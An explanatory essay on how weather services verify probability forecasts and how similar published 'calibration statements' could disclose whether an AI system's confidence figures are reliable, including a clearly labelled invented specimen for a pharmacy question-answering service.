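Weather forecasters verify a 30% chance of rain by collecting many such forecasts and counting how often it rained. They can't check a single forecast against a better instrument, as a laboratory can with a thermometer. An AI system's confidence in its answers is verified in the same way. Some weather services have been verifying their forecasts like this for decades, and international rules now require some of them to publish the results.

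### Why forecasters could become calibrated

A forecaster who states the chance of rain twice a day can check more than 700 forecasts a year, each within about a day. A rain gauge is enough to check most of them, and the public can see whether it rained. Since 1950, forecasters have also had the Brier score, which rewards them for stating the probability they believe. Doctors and lawyers estimate probabilities too, but they often learn the outcome months later or not at all.

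The idea of attaching confidence to a weather forecast is older than the score. In 1906, W. E. Cooke proposed a five-point scale, which Gill, Rubiera and colleagues (2008) quote in their guidelines for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. Cooke expected forecasts marked 4 to be wrong about one time in ten and those marked 3 about four times in ten, which anyone could have tested by counting the errors.

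The US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began giving the public probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared thousands of rain probabilities issued by Chicago forecasters over four years with how often it rained. The points on the reliability diagram lay close to the diagonal, meaning that it rained about as often as the forecasters had predicted. The forecasters had computer guidance but chose the final probabilities by judgement.

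Murphy and Winkler also ran experiments in the 1970s in which forecasters gave two ranges for the day's highest or lowest temperature, one with a 50% chance of containing it and one with a 75% chance. In one experiment the ranges contained 45% and 73% of the temperatures, and in another 54% and 79%. Murphy and Winkler attributed these close matches to the forecasters' long practice at stating probabilities in their daily work. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group of forecasters who had worked without feedback.

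Many weather probabilities now come from ensembles. A computer runs a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs that produce rain gives the probability of rain. Gill and colleagues warn forecasters not to assume that these probabilities are reliable. Mailier, Jolliffe and Stephenson (2006), in *Quality of Weather Forecasts*, give an example with 182 daily forecasts from an ensemble of 51 runs. For forecasts three to five days ahead, ranges meant to contain the day's average temperature 90% of the time contained it 86% to 88% of the time. The ranges for one or two days ahead were much too narrow.

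Ranges taken from a century of temperature records for the same place were almost perfectly reliable, but too wide to be useful to anyone who wanted to know about a particular day. On a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses, the ensemble did far better than the historical ranges at short lead times and lost its advantage only at nine days ahead.

### Publishing verification as a condition of designation

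Seasonal forecasts are much harder to verify because each season comes only once a year. A typical forecast might give the next three months a 50% chance of being warmer than normal, a 30% chance of being near normal and a 20% chance of being colder. Each category covers a third of past years, so a forecaster with no information would give each a 33% chance.

According to WMO's *WIPPS Seasonal Prediction*, 15 of the centres that make these forecasts are WMO-designated Global Producing Centres for Seasonal Prediction, which supply forecasts to national weather services around the world. In its manual for forecasting centres, updated in June 2024, WMO (2023) requires any centre that wants the designation to publish verification statistics on its own website.

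The statistics come from hindcasts, which are forecasts for past years made with the centre's current system. The hindcasts must cover at least 15 years, and WMO recommends including at least 1993 to 2016. For temperature and rainfall in each season, the centre compares the hindcast probabilities with what happened and draws reliability diagrams. It must also provide relative operating characteristic (ROC) diagrams, which show how well the probabilities separate years when an event happened from years when it did not.

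Each reliability diagram comes with a histogram of how often the system gave each probability, which the diagram alone does not show. The histogram also shows sharpness, which is how far the probabilities depart from the long-run frequency. If that frequency is 33%, a system that always gives probabilities close to 33% has little sharpness, and the Met Office tells its users that such a system gives them little beyond the historical averages.

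The Met Office also explains how to use the diagrams. In its example, when the system gives a 65% chance of an unusually warm season, one follows about 55% of the time. Users can therefore roughly correct the probability on the forecast map, just as a thermometer's owner can correct a reading using the error listed on its calibration certificate.

The WMO rules set no minimum score, so a centre with badly calibrated probabilities can keep its designation as long as it meets the other conditions. Anyone can see how poor the calibration is. A centre that falls short of the mandatory specifications must report this to WMO and publish the details on a website. If the matter reaches WMO's Congress or Executive Council, that body must reconsider the designation.

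Requiring hindcasts from the current system also provides a record for a new version that would otherwise have none. When a seasonal forecasting centre upgrades its system, it runs the new version over past years, so it can publish a record without waiting decades. An AI developer could likewise run a new model on old test questions, provided the model had not seen the answers in training.

### What the reliability diagrams can miss

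Even 24 years of hindcasts contain only 24 winters, so if a system gave a 33% chance of a warm winter at one location every year, the 95% margin on the observed frequency would be about 19 percentage points. WMO therefore has the centres pool their results over three regions, each covering about a third of the Earth's surface: the tropics, the rest of the Northern Hemisphere and the rest of the Southern Hemisphere.

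The northern region has about 4,000 points on the grid that WMO specifies, so 24 winters produce roughly 100,000 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. These amount to far fewer independent cases, because a warm winter usually affects thousands of kilometres at once. A diagram drawn from them can therefore look much more precise than it is. Error bars would show this uncertainty, but WMO only recommends them and does not require them.

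Pooling can also hide opposite errors. A system could be overconfident in Canada and underconfident in China and still produce a good reliability diagram for the northern region. WMO does require ROC results for individual grid points, but these depend only on how the system ranks the years, so they would be the same if every probability were ten points too high.

The rules for daily weather put less emphasis on calibration. The mandatory probability measure for global ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature by combining the scores for every possible threshold. Like the Brier score, it combines calibration and resolution in a single number. The tables needed to draw reliability diagrams are recommended but not required.

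Centres verify most of these ensemble forecasts against their own analysis, a reconstruction of the atmosphere from observations and the centre's own model. This will not reveal an error that the model makes in both the forecast and the analysis. For rainfall, WMO recommends using observations from weather stations instead.

When centres report how often their forecasts of events such as strong wind or heavy rain were right and wrong, WMO requires them to give counts instead of percentages, so that readers can work out the sample size. The same rule would suit AI disclosures well.

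### Lead centres and the 2012 compliance review

Users need to compare forecasting centres, so WMO appoints lead centres to collect verification results and present them consistently. WMO's *Forecast Verifications* lists separate lead centres for ensembles, single-valued forecasts and long-range forecasts. The arrangements for seasonal forecasts have changed considerably since 2012, and so have most of the names.

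| | In 2012 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Designated centres | 12 Global Producing Centres for Long-Range Forecasts | 15 Global Producing Centres for Seasonal Prediction |
| Verification standard | Standardized Verification System for Long-Range Forecasts | Standardized Verification System for Seasonal Prediction |
| Who calculates the scores | Each centre, which sends them to a lead centre | The lead centre |
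| Hosts of the lead centre | Weather services of Australia and Canada | Weather services of South Korea and the United States |

The WMO's *Expert Team on Extended and Long-Range Forecasting Final Report* (2012) records how well the centres were complying. Representatives of all 12 reported on their own centres, and the team compared these reports with the designation criteria. Five centres complied fully, and the team congratulated them by name. It described others as being in a "temporary period of non-compliance", several of them because a major upgrade to the forecasting system had strained the resources they needed to stay compliant.

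Some centres were also late in sending verification scores to the lead centre. Two of the 12 centres did not share their hindcasts with the group that combined the forecasts, so the group could not include every centre in its combined probabilities. Nobody had yet verified the combined forecasts.

The team discussed having one centre verify everybody's forecasts, which would have standardised the results, but rejected the idea as impractical, mainly because of the work involved. WMO has since adopted it, and the lead centre now carries out the standard verification of every centre's hindcasts, according to WMO's *Global Producing Centres for Seasonal Prediction (GPCs-SP)*.

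A centre that is late with its scores can therefore no longer delay their publication, as long as it supplies its hindcasts. The lead centre is not fully independent, because the South Korean and American services that host it also run two of the 15 producing centres. But WMO's fixed methods limit how far those services can favour their own forecasts, and the lead centre redistributes the producing centres' data, which makes it easier for others to check its work.

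### Hindcasts and live forecasts

Hindcasts are a weaker test than forecasts issued before the event. Developers already know what happened in the past years and can, even unintentionally, adjust a system until it does well on them. Mailier and colleagues advise verifiers to avoid hindcasts where possible. This is seldom realistic for seasonal forecasts, because a new system would need decades to build up a record of real-time forecasts.

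The 2012 team saw a "significant need" to document, soon after each season ended, how well live forecasts had done. The lead centre had neither the resources nor the mandate to do this, so the team suggested that centres publish the results themselves.

Some organisations publish live records of how their forecasts performed. *Seasonal Climate Verifications*, from the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) at Columbia University, covers forecasts the institute has issued since late 1997. Barnston, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, found that the forecasts' skill was modest on average over the globe and higher in the tropics. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Reliability diagrams for each season* has a separate set of diagrams for each season's one-month forecasts, up to spring 2026.

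The UK government asked how good seasonal forecasts are on a scale of 1 to 5. *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts* took up this question and argued that the rating should depend first on reliability. It rated the seasonal system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and found that the results varied widely by region and variable. Forecasts of summer rainfall in northern Europe did exceptionally badly, so a single rating for the whole system would have misled users there.

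### Commercial forecasters in Britain

WMO's rules cover the centres it designates but not the many companies that sell forecasts to farmers, shops and energy traders. In a survey for the Royal Meteorological Society, Mailier and colleagues found that sellers and buyers gave very different accounts of the British forecast market.

| | Providers (18 responses) | Users (16 responses) |
|---|---|---|
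| Issue or receive assessments of forecast quality | 16 | 7 |
| Issue or receive assessments in numbers | 14 | 6 |

Nine of the 16 users said they received no quality assessments from their providers. This does not prove that providers were exaggerating, because the users were not a sample of those providers' customers. Four of the six users who received numbers were in the energy business and none were in retail, so some providers may have sent assessments only to customers who cared about them.

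The sample was also small and probably unrepresentative. Of the 25 providers invited, 12 responded, and seven of the 18 responses came from different departments of the Met Office. Several large companies refused to take part, and some providers chose not to pass the survey on to their customers. The companies that answered were probably more open about quality than the rest, so the true situation may have been worse.

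The assessments that did reach users could also mislead them. Mailier and colleagues examined forecasts of whether the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects European winters, would be positive or negative. The forecasts were right in 67% of 55 winters, significantly better than tossing a coin. But predicting that the index would have the same sign as its average over the previous two winters was right 69% of the time.

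On a closely related version of the index, a rule that always predicted the prevailing sign scored 71% without correctly predicting a single change. A company could truthfully advertise a 67% success rate for forecasts that were no better than ones based only on the last two winters. Mailier and colleagues therefore recommend that providers who claim skill say which simple forecast they are comparing theirs with. They also want providers to report margins of error and describe their methods well enough for a customer or third party to repeat the assessment.

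Most respondents thought an independent monitoring body would be useful but not necessary. An official watchdog would have needed funding from the industry, which Mailier and colleagues thought unlikely. They instead proposed a voluntary scheme in which the Royal Meteorological Society would write a code of practice, accredit companies that followed it, and have independent auditors check them regularly.

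The proposal had a problem because companies with the least to gain from an audit could stay out, and more than half of the providers had already declined to answer a questionnaire. Accreditation can still help if customers learn to ask for it, but many of the users surveyed showed little interest in forecast quality. The Society's existing qualification, Chartered Meteorologist, is not a substitute because it assesses a person's competence rather than a company's record.

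### Weaknesses in national services

National weather services have not always verified their forecasts either. WMO's *Verification* describes a 1997 survey in which only 57% of them had a formal verification programme. All the services that said who received the results gave them to their own staff, but only about a quarter gave them to government authorities and other users. *Verification* advises services to give the public only "condensed, relevant, and interpreted information", which gives them a lot of discretion over what to omit.

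*Challenges of Operational Weather Forecast Verification and Evaluation* (Pagano, Casati and colleagues, 2024) draws on workshops and polls with staff of weather agencies in six countries. Staff described inadequate methods for verifying both old and new kinds of forecast, and observations that were incomplete or uncertain. They said that simple scores don't capture what users experience, and that people often misunderstand complex verification results. They also mentioned a shortage of resources and worries about damage to their agencies' reputations.

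Even these public bodies, with their long tradition of verification, worry about their reputations. An AI company that competes for customers has more reason to worry about publishing a bad reliability diagram.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology has spent more than a decade trying to improve how it verifies its forecasts. *Enhancing Forecast Verification in National Meteorological and Hydrological Services* (Pagano, 2025) describes the resulting framework, which includes a template for planning new verification work and a tool for finding gaps in existing work. Pagano reports that the Bureau now has better forecasts and greater trust among users, but still has problems with data, resources and connecting computer systems. The main practical lesson for AI developers may be Pagano and colleagues' recommendation that agencies make verification a central consideration when they design a forecasting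 system.

### Verifying AI weather models

In 2025 ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which learned from past weather data. ECMWF still runs its older model, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. Verifiers can compare the two directly because they can check both against the same observations. Mailier and colleagues had already recommended measuring a forecast's quality without regard to how it was made.

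According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5% to 15% smaller than the physics-based model's for most variables up to 15 days ahead. Its rainfall forecasts gain up to a day, so its six-day forecast can be about as good as the physics-based model's five-day forecast. It also predicts where tropical cyclones will go much better, but tends to underestimate their strength.

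A model that smooths out extremes avoids some large misses, which lowers its average error and can hide the fault. Mailier and colleagues had warned about this effect in older forecasts. AIFS also uses a coarser grid than the physics-based model (31 km against 9 km), which makes intense storms harder to represent. A low average error does not show whether a model's probabilities are calibrated, so AI ensembles need reliability diagrams as much as the older ones do.

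Hindcasts are a bigger problem for AI models than for physics-based ones. An AI model is trained directly on past weather, so its score on those same years would partly reflect memorization. Researchers at Google DeepMind avoided this with GenCast, an AI model that produces ensembles, by training it on data up to 2018 and testing it on 2019. In their 2024 paper, GenCast outscored ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

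One test year is enough for daily weather forecasts because it contains hundreds of them. Seasonal forecasts need many more years, and setting aside the 15 that WMO requires would remove about a third of the high-quality satellite-era records. Developers can instead train the model several times, leaving out different years each time, and test each version on the years left out. This takes more computation, and the system that goes into service is not identical to any version tested.

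### What people understand by "30% chance of rain"

A calibrated probability helps people only if they know what event it refers to. Gill and colleagues describe an Australian survey that asked what a 30% chance of rain in a city forecast meant. Of the respondents, 55% took it as the chance of rain somewhere in the city, and 36% as the chance of rain everywhere in it. The two groups could draw different conclusions from the same reliability diagram.

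People seem to understand probability forecasts better when they are used to them. Gigerenzer and colleagues found in 2005 that most people in New York, where forecasts had included probabilities for decades, understood that a 30% chance of rain means rain on about three in ten days with that forecast. In four European cities without that tradition, most people took it to mean rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. The cities differ in other ways too, so the study cannot show that familiarity was the cause.

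Words are less precise than numbers. People tend to use stronger words for a 10% chance of heavy rain than for a 10% chance of light rain. Listeners expect this exaggeration, so when they hear about a dangerous event, they assume the risk is lower than the words suggest. Gill and colleagues therefore advise forecasters to give numerical probabilities together with words that have fixed definitions. In their scale, for example, "likely" means 70% to 89%, and "very unlikely" means 1% to 9%.

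Fixed definitions are easy to get wrong. The guidelines also reproduce the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's likelihood scale but swap two figures, so that "very likely" means more than 99% and "virtually certain" means more than 90%.

Colours can also mislead. An Australian map showing the chance of above-average rain used warm colours for probabilities below 50% and green for those just above, so a 49% chance looked like a forecast of drought and a 51% chance looked like a forecast of a wet season. The Bureau of Meteorology replaced the colours between 40% and 60% with white and grey.

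Under the guidelines, weather services should also show how skilful seasonal forecasts have been, for instance by blanking out the parts of the map where skill is low. Where a system has no skill, the forecaster should give only the long-run frequency. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* also warns users about signals that have been unreliable in the past. An AI system could likewise withhold its confidence figure on topics where tests have shown that figure to be uninformative.

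### Experiments on decisions with probabilities

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested whether probabilities improve decisions, which surveys of understanding do not show. Participants played the manager of a road-maintenance company and decided whether to salt the roads after seeing a forecast of the overnight low temperature. Salting cost $1,000. If they did not salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty.

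If the probability of freezing is p, leaving the roads unsalted costs $6,000 × p on average. Salting is therefore cheaper whenever p is more than 1/6, or about 17%. A manager who salts only when freezing is more likely than not will lose money.

Some participants saw only the temperature, and others also saw the probability of freezing. Those who saw the probability made better decisions overall, salting more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not. They also trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions on its own, but participants who received both the advice and the probability did best.

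Joslyn and LeClerc also varied how accurate the temperature forecasts were. When errors grew, participants who saw only the temperature became reluctant to act. The effect was weaker among those who also saw probabilities, perhaps because people who are told there is a 30% chance of freezing already know that the night will probably stay above freezing.

LeClerc and Joslyn used the same task in a later experiment, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), and varied how often the advice to salt proved unnecessary. More false alarms made participants somewhat less likely to follow the advice. Adding a probability again improved their compliance and their decisions.

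*Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2022) reviews the wider research and concludes that most people can make sense of probabilities and tend to make better decisions with them, although much depends on how they are presented. This is fairly strong evidence for including probabilities in forecasts, but their benefit in real emergencies is less certain because many of the experiments used artificial tasks with small stakes.

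The benefit also depends on calibration. Suppose the forecast gives a 20% chance of freezing, but it freezes on only 10% of such nights. A manager who trusts the figure spends $1,000 to avoid an average loss of $600. A reliability diagram would show the error, but the road-salting experiments did not test whether people would look at one or know how to use it.

### Who uses published track records

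Participants in the road-salting experiments learned about forecast errors by experiencing them night by night, whereas a published record tells people about errors they have not experienced. There is much less evidence on whether people use such records, and it comes from website statistics and surveys.

The 2012 WMO team looked at visits to the lead centre's verification website. Few people used the main page, and very few looked at individual scores. Maps of forecast skill were the most popular. Visits to them peaked around October 2011, when a La Niña, a cooling of the tropical Pacific that affects weather worldwide, was beginning. The team thought users needed training in reading the scores, and it asked each centre to write a short summary of where and when its forecasts are skilful.

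Some experts did use the records. ACMAD, a climate centre for Africa, used the lead centre's verification results when preparing forecasts for the continent. Its staff were trained to interpret the results and could give national weather services the conclusions without the diagrams.

In the British survey, all 16 users said they were satisfied with the forecasts they bought, including those who had never received an assessment. Mailier and colleagues suggest that such users may care more about price and quality of service. But all six energy companies in the survey made their own numerical assessments, whether or not their provider supplied any, and they were six of the seven users who relied on such assessments to choose which forecast to buy.

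## What a calibration statement should contain

A calibration statement is a document or data record that discloses whether a system's confidence figures have been verified. It should have a full version that lets an auditor judge or repeat the test, and a one-line version that appears beside each answer. Experience with weather forecasts suggests that both are needed, because a few specialists, such as the energy companies in the British survey, will work through detailed results, but most people never open them.

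### What the figure means and where it comes from

The first entry should define the event whose probability the system states. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) recounts the case of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model rated patients with asthma as lower-risk because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care. Its figures could have been perfectly calibrated as chances of death under the usual treatment, but a doctor who read them as chances of death without that treatment might have sent vulnerable patients home. A safer definition would be "death during this hospital stay, given the care such patients normally receive". For a chatbot, the entry should specify whether the figure applies to one claim or the whole answer, and what counts as correct.

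The statement should also name the method that produces the confidence figure. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compared three methods on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it rated the emotional intensity of texts. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.194 when the confidence came from the token probabilities of the answer, 0.475 when the model stated its confidence, and 0.626 when the confidence came from the probability the model gave to its own answer being true. If the statement omitted the method, a developer could publish the result for the first method and sell a product that uses the third.

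Even "token probability" is ambiguous. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives a probability of 0.30 to "A", 0.10 to the other letters combined, and the rest to words such as "The". Its confidence in A is 0.30 if the tester uses the raw probability, and 0.75 if the tester divides that by the total for all the letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tried both definitions on five small models and five tests. The two ECEs differed by 0.149 on average, and in one case they were 0.891 and 0.066. Part of the difference came from an inconsistency in how the researchers identified each model's answer, but with a consistent rule the average difference was still 0.114.

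The statement should include the model version and the instructions, because even the instructions' position in the prompt can affect accuracy. In the same study, Llama-3.2-3B sorted news stories correctly 75% of the time with the instruction in one position and 28% with it in another. Larger models may be less sensitive, but the statement should still reproduce the instructions word for word. It should also list the settings and tools. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for researchers who use language models to label text, also recommends recording the date of the run and the numerical precision.

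### The questions and the grading

The statement has to describe the population of questions and how the tester sampled it, because the results apply only to questions like those in the test. It should also disclose whether anyone used the same questions to adjust the confidence figures. Relabelling 90% as 85% removes the error on the 1,000 answers by construction, so only new answers can show whether the correction works. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) divided the 520 scenarios for each model into 240 to fit a correction, 80 to choose between versions, 100 to set an error margin and 100 used only for the final test.

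Some answers can't be used in a calibration test because they lack a readable confidence figure. With one wording of the prompt, the Mistral-7B model in Karmakar and Chatterjee's study gave a readable figure for only 0.2% of its answers on a sentiment test. A tester who left out the other answers without saying so would be reporting on a tiny and possibly unusual fraction of the model's output.

Grading can change the result even more. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a fault in their grading program, which looked for the chosen letter at the start of a reply or of its last line. When the models reasoned before answering, the program marked most of their right answers wrong, and average accuracy on a set of science questions was 14%. Searching the same replies for phrases like "the correct answer is B" gave 75.5%. A model that stated 75% confidence would have looked very overconfident under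 the first method and almost perfectly calibrated under the second. The researchers could find the fault because they had kept the replies, so a calibration statement should record where the replies are stored.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, has entries for human graders' training, how many graders marked each question, whether the grading was blind, and who wrote the answer key. In a calibration test, graders should not see the confidence figures, since they might grade confident answers more leniently.

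### Results, subgroups and resolution

The results should give the number of answers at each confidence level, the number that were right, and the observed frequency with its interval. They must also show the direction of any error, because an overseer should check more answers if the system is overconfident and fewer if it is underconfident.

Subgroup results expose errors that cancel in the total, as they did for drug doses and interactions. Sometimes the subgroups need to combine characteristics. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges noted that the company employed many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white and the Black people it hired for its factories were men, so neither total revealed the problem.

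Splitting the 600 answers given with 90% confidence into 20 equal groups would leave 30 in each, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The statement should therefore list the groups the tester chose before seeing the results, including those that turned out too small to support a conclusion.

The statement also needs a measure of resolution. Without one, the system that gave 74% confidence to every answer would look perfect. Evaluations of medical models often omit calibration instead. Sendak and colleagues point out that the usual metric, the ranking score AUROC, does not measure calibration.

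### Who tested, and for how long the result holds

Readers need to know who chose the questions, who graded the answers, who paid for the test, and whether the developer could have stopped publication. Without this information, they can't tell an outside test from marketing, or know whether somebody ran several tests and published only the best result.

A date is essential because hosted models change. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* notes that a model's outputs may differ after publication, so exact reproduction is possible only from the archived outputs. An expiry date limits how long a gradual change can go unnoticed. For sudden changes, the statement should also list events that void the result immediately, such as a new model version, new instructions, a different way of producing the confidence estimates, or a new group of users.

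The last entry should list known gaps. In their example for a program that detects smiles, Mitchell and colleagues disclose that the test data had no information on skin type, although earlier work had found disproportionate errors by skin type. A reader who saw only the results by age and sex could easily assume that the testers had checked skin type and found no problem.

### Four statuses

A short status can tell the overseer what kind of evidence there is.

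| Status | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Untested | Nobody has published a comparison of this system's confidence figures with outcomes |
| Tested by the developer | The developer, or someone working under its direction, ran the test and published a full statement |
| Tested independently | An organisation with no stake in the result chose the sample, controlled the grading and published a full statement |
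| Expired or out of scope | A statement exists, but it has lapsed or does not cover this answer |

These statuses describe the strength of the evidence, not how well calibrated the system is. An independent test may find very poor calibration, so the status should always appear with the test result.

The last status, "out of scope", depends on the question as well as the system. The same service could be "tested independently" for a question about an adult's dose and "out of scope" for one about a child's. The label on an out-of-scope answer should come before the confidence figure and give the reason: "Not tested on questions about children. The system's own estimate is 90%." Software that automatically accepts answers above a confidence threshold should treat this answer as having no confidence figure. A hospital worried that staff would focus on the 90% could hide it, as the temperature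 program in the metrology demonstration hides corrected readings outside the tested range.

A system needs a way to detect when an answer is out of scope. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes "uncertainty wrappers", programs that run alongside a model and check whether each input falls within the model's intended scope. For a system that recognises traffic signs, the wrapper might check whether the car's GPS coordinates are within the intended area. That check can't be applied to questions typed into a chatbot, because they have no coordinates.

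Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, calculate how much out-of-scope use weakens a test result. Since nobody can test a system representatively on everything outside its scope, they assume that it always fails there. If e is the highest error rate compatible with the test and s is the share of use that is out of scope, the overall error rate is at most

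e(1 − s) + s.

Their example is a stop-sign detector for German roads that must miss no more than 0.2% of signs. If 0.05% of its use will be out of scope, perhaps because the car crosses into France, the test has to show a miss rate of about 0.15% or less.

For the 1,000 answers, the lower end of the interval at 90% confidence is 82.1% right, so e is 17.9%. The worst case falls to 78% right if 5% of users' questions are out of scope, and to 57% if 30% are. For a chatbot that people ask about everything, a worst-case figure for all use would soon become useless, and labels on individual answers would be more helpful.

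### A specimen for the 1,000 answers

The specimen below uses the results of the 1,000-answer example, with invented details for the rest.

| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Status | Tested independently |
| Event | The answer contains no error that a hospital pharmacist would consider clinically important |
| Source of confidence | The model states 50%, 70% or 90% after its answer |
| System | Version 4.1, web search off, instructions attached in full |
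| Population | Questions about adults that hospital pharmacists typed into the service in April 2026, in English |
| Sample | 1,020 questions drawn at random, none of them used to train or adjust the system; 20 left out because the reply had no readable confidence |
| Grading | Two pharmacists marked each answer without seeing its confidence, and a third settled disagreements; a second panel re-marked 100 answers and differed on two |
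| Calibration | ECE 0.06; reliability term 0.0045 |
| Resolution | 0.0189; Brier score 0.178, against 0.192 for a constant 74% |
| Tester and funding | A university pharmacy department; the developer paid a fixed fee and could not block publication |
| Dates | Tested in May 2026, issued 1 June 2026, expires 30 August 2026 |
| Void if | The model, instructions, tools or source of confidence change, or the service opens to patients |
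| Known gaps | No questions about children; no follow-up questions; too few answers at 50% to divide by topic |

The results would follow in a separate table.

| Stated confidence | Topic | Right / answers | Observed frequency (95% interval) | Stated minus observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | All | 510 / 600 | 85% (82.1% to 87.9%) | +5 points |
| 90% | Doses | 285 / 300 | 95% (92.5% to 97.5%) | −5 points |
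| 90% | Interactions | 225 / 300 | 75% (70.1% to 79.9%) | +15 points |
| 70% | All | 180 / 300 | 60% (54.5% to 65.5%) | +10 points |
| 50% | All | 50 / 100 | 50% (40.2% to 59.8%) | 0 points |

The one-line version should use the narrowest row that fits the question and is based on enough answers. The line shown to a pharmacist asking about a drug interaction would depend on the date and version.

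| Situation | Line beside the answer |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | 90% confidence. Independent test, May 2026: 225 of 300 interaction answers at this level were right (75%). |
| October 2026, same version | Test expired 30 August 2026. The system's own estimate is 90%; in May, 225 of 300 such answers were right. |
| After a model update | This version is untested. The system's own estimate is 90%. |

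Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted information about a model to be available at all times, preferably inside the software. They complained about developers' jargon and suggested using familiar statistical terms such as false positives. A count like "225 of 300" should suit them better than an ECE, although the interviews did not test this wording.

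### Published templates

*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) proposes the closest published template for such a statement, an "uncertainty certificate" for AI systems based on the certificates that laboratories issue for instruments. It is a signed, machine-readable file with fields for the model, the data, the test sample, a score with its 95% interval, and the method used to calculate both.

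Their worked example covers a simulated pair of checks on an AI agent, one before each action and one after. The score is 0.808, with an interval from 0.768 to 0.847, and the certificate has a recalibration date ninety days after issue. A policy requiring a score of 0.75 would allow the action because the whole interval is above 0.75, while one requiring 0.80 would escalate the decision because 0.80 lies inside the interval.

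The 0.808 is a composite compliance score that combines accuracy, robustness and explainability. It does not measure confidence in single answers or whether that confidence is calibrated. The accuracy component depends only on how the system ranks cases, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. A calibration statement could still adopt the signature and the expiry date, although a signature does not make a poor test valid. The ninety-day expiry period is too long for a service that changes weekly and may be shorter than necessary for a fixed model with stable users.

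Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, an older and simpler format, as one- or two-page records to accompany a released model, with sections on intended uses, test data, results by subgroup and caveats. Their suggested prompts include confidence intervals but not calibration. One of their examples compares the first and fifth versions of a program that scores comments for toxicity. The first performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth performed much better, which is a good argument for a new card with every release. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and doubted that standardisation would soon prevent misleading cards.

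Sendak and colleagues' "Model Facts" is a one-page label for clinicians, laid out like a medicine label. It emphasizes directions and warnings. The example label, for a model that predicts sepsis, has a warning not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation. Each hospital that adopts a model needs a new label with local results. Sendak and colleagues wanted the design rigorously tested before anyone adopted it, but by 2023 their institute at Duke University was making the labels for its machine-learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*.

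| | Uncertainty certificate | Model card | Model Facts label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | Software and compliance staff | Developers, buyers, policymakers | Clinicians |
| Calibration of single answers | Not covered | No prompt for it | No section for it |
| Renewal | By a fixed date | With each model release | For each new setting, and over time |
| Safeguard | Digital signature | The creator's integrity | Approval by a hospital committee |

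### Summary scores and pass marks

A single score can depend heavily on choices its confidence interval doesn't reflect, which is a problem for buyers who would like one number for each system they compare. When Sokolov and colleagues changed the type of disturbance they used to test robustness, the composite scores for their simulated agent checks rose by 1.1 to 3.4 times the width of the confidence interval. The specimen's ECE of 0.06 has a similar weakness because it doesn't show the 15-point error on interactions.

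How much an error matters also depends on the decision. Canal and colleagues describe a player who can keep $20 or give it up to open a box that holds either $100 or nothing. Opening the box is worthwhile if the chance of $100 is above 20%. (They put the threshold at 25%, apparently by subtracting the $20 twice.) A player who relies on an estimate of 25% when the true chance is 15% will open the box and lose money on average. An estimate of 80% when the true chance is 60% does no harm, although the error is twice as large. An overseer therefore needs to see the results near their own threshold, which a single average doesn't show. The Brier score is a reasonable single number for ranking systems that answered the same questions.

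A pass mark reduces the calibration statement to yes or no. People will use it, but they can't use it to correct the system's estimates, and no single mark suits both a hospital and a film-recommendation service. It would be better for testers to publish the measured error and for buyers to set their own pass marks and a rule for borderline results.

Suppose a hospital requires at least 80% of the answers given at 90% confidence to be right. It could use Sokolov and colleagues' three verdicts: pass if the whole interval is above the requirement, fail if it is all below, and undecided otherwise. The specimen system passes for all questions together (82.1% to 87.9%) and fails for interactions (70.1% to 79.9%). If the hospital raised its requirement to 85%, the verdict for all questions together would be undecided and the hospital would need a larger test.

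### Statements for chains of agents

Many AI products pass work between agents. One agent might extract a patient's medicines from a record, for example, and a second might look for interactions. If each has a statement showing 90% accuracy, a developer might multiply the two and claim 81% for the chain. The exact formula for agents A and B is

P(final answer right) = P(A right) × P(B right | A right) + P(A wrong) × P(B right | A wrong).

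A test of B on correct inputs estimates only the second factor, P(B right | A right). The test doesn't include A's mistakes, so B's statement doesn't cover how often B recovers from them. If B recovers from 30% of them, the chain is right 84% of the time.

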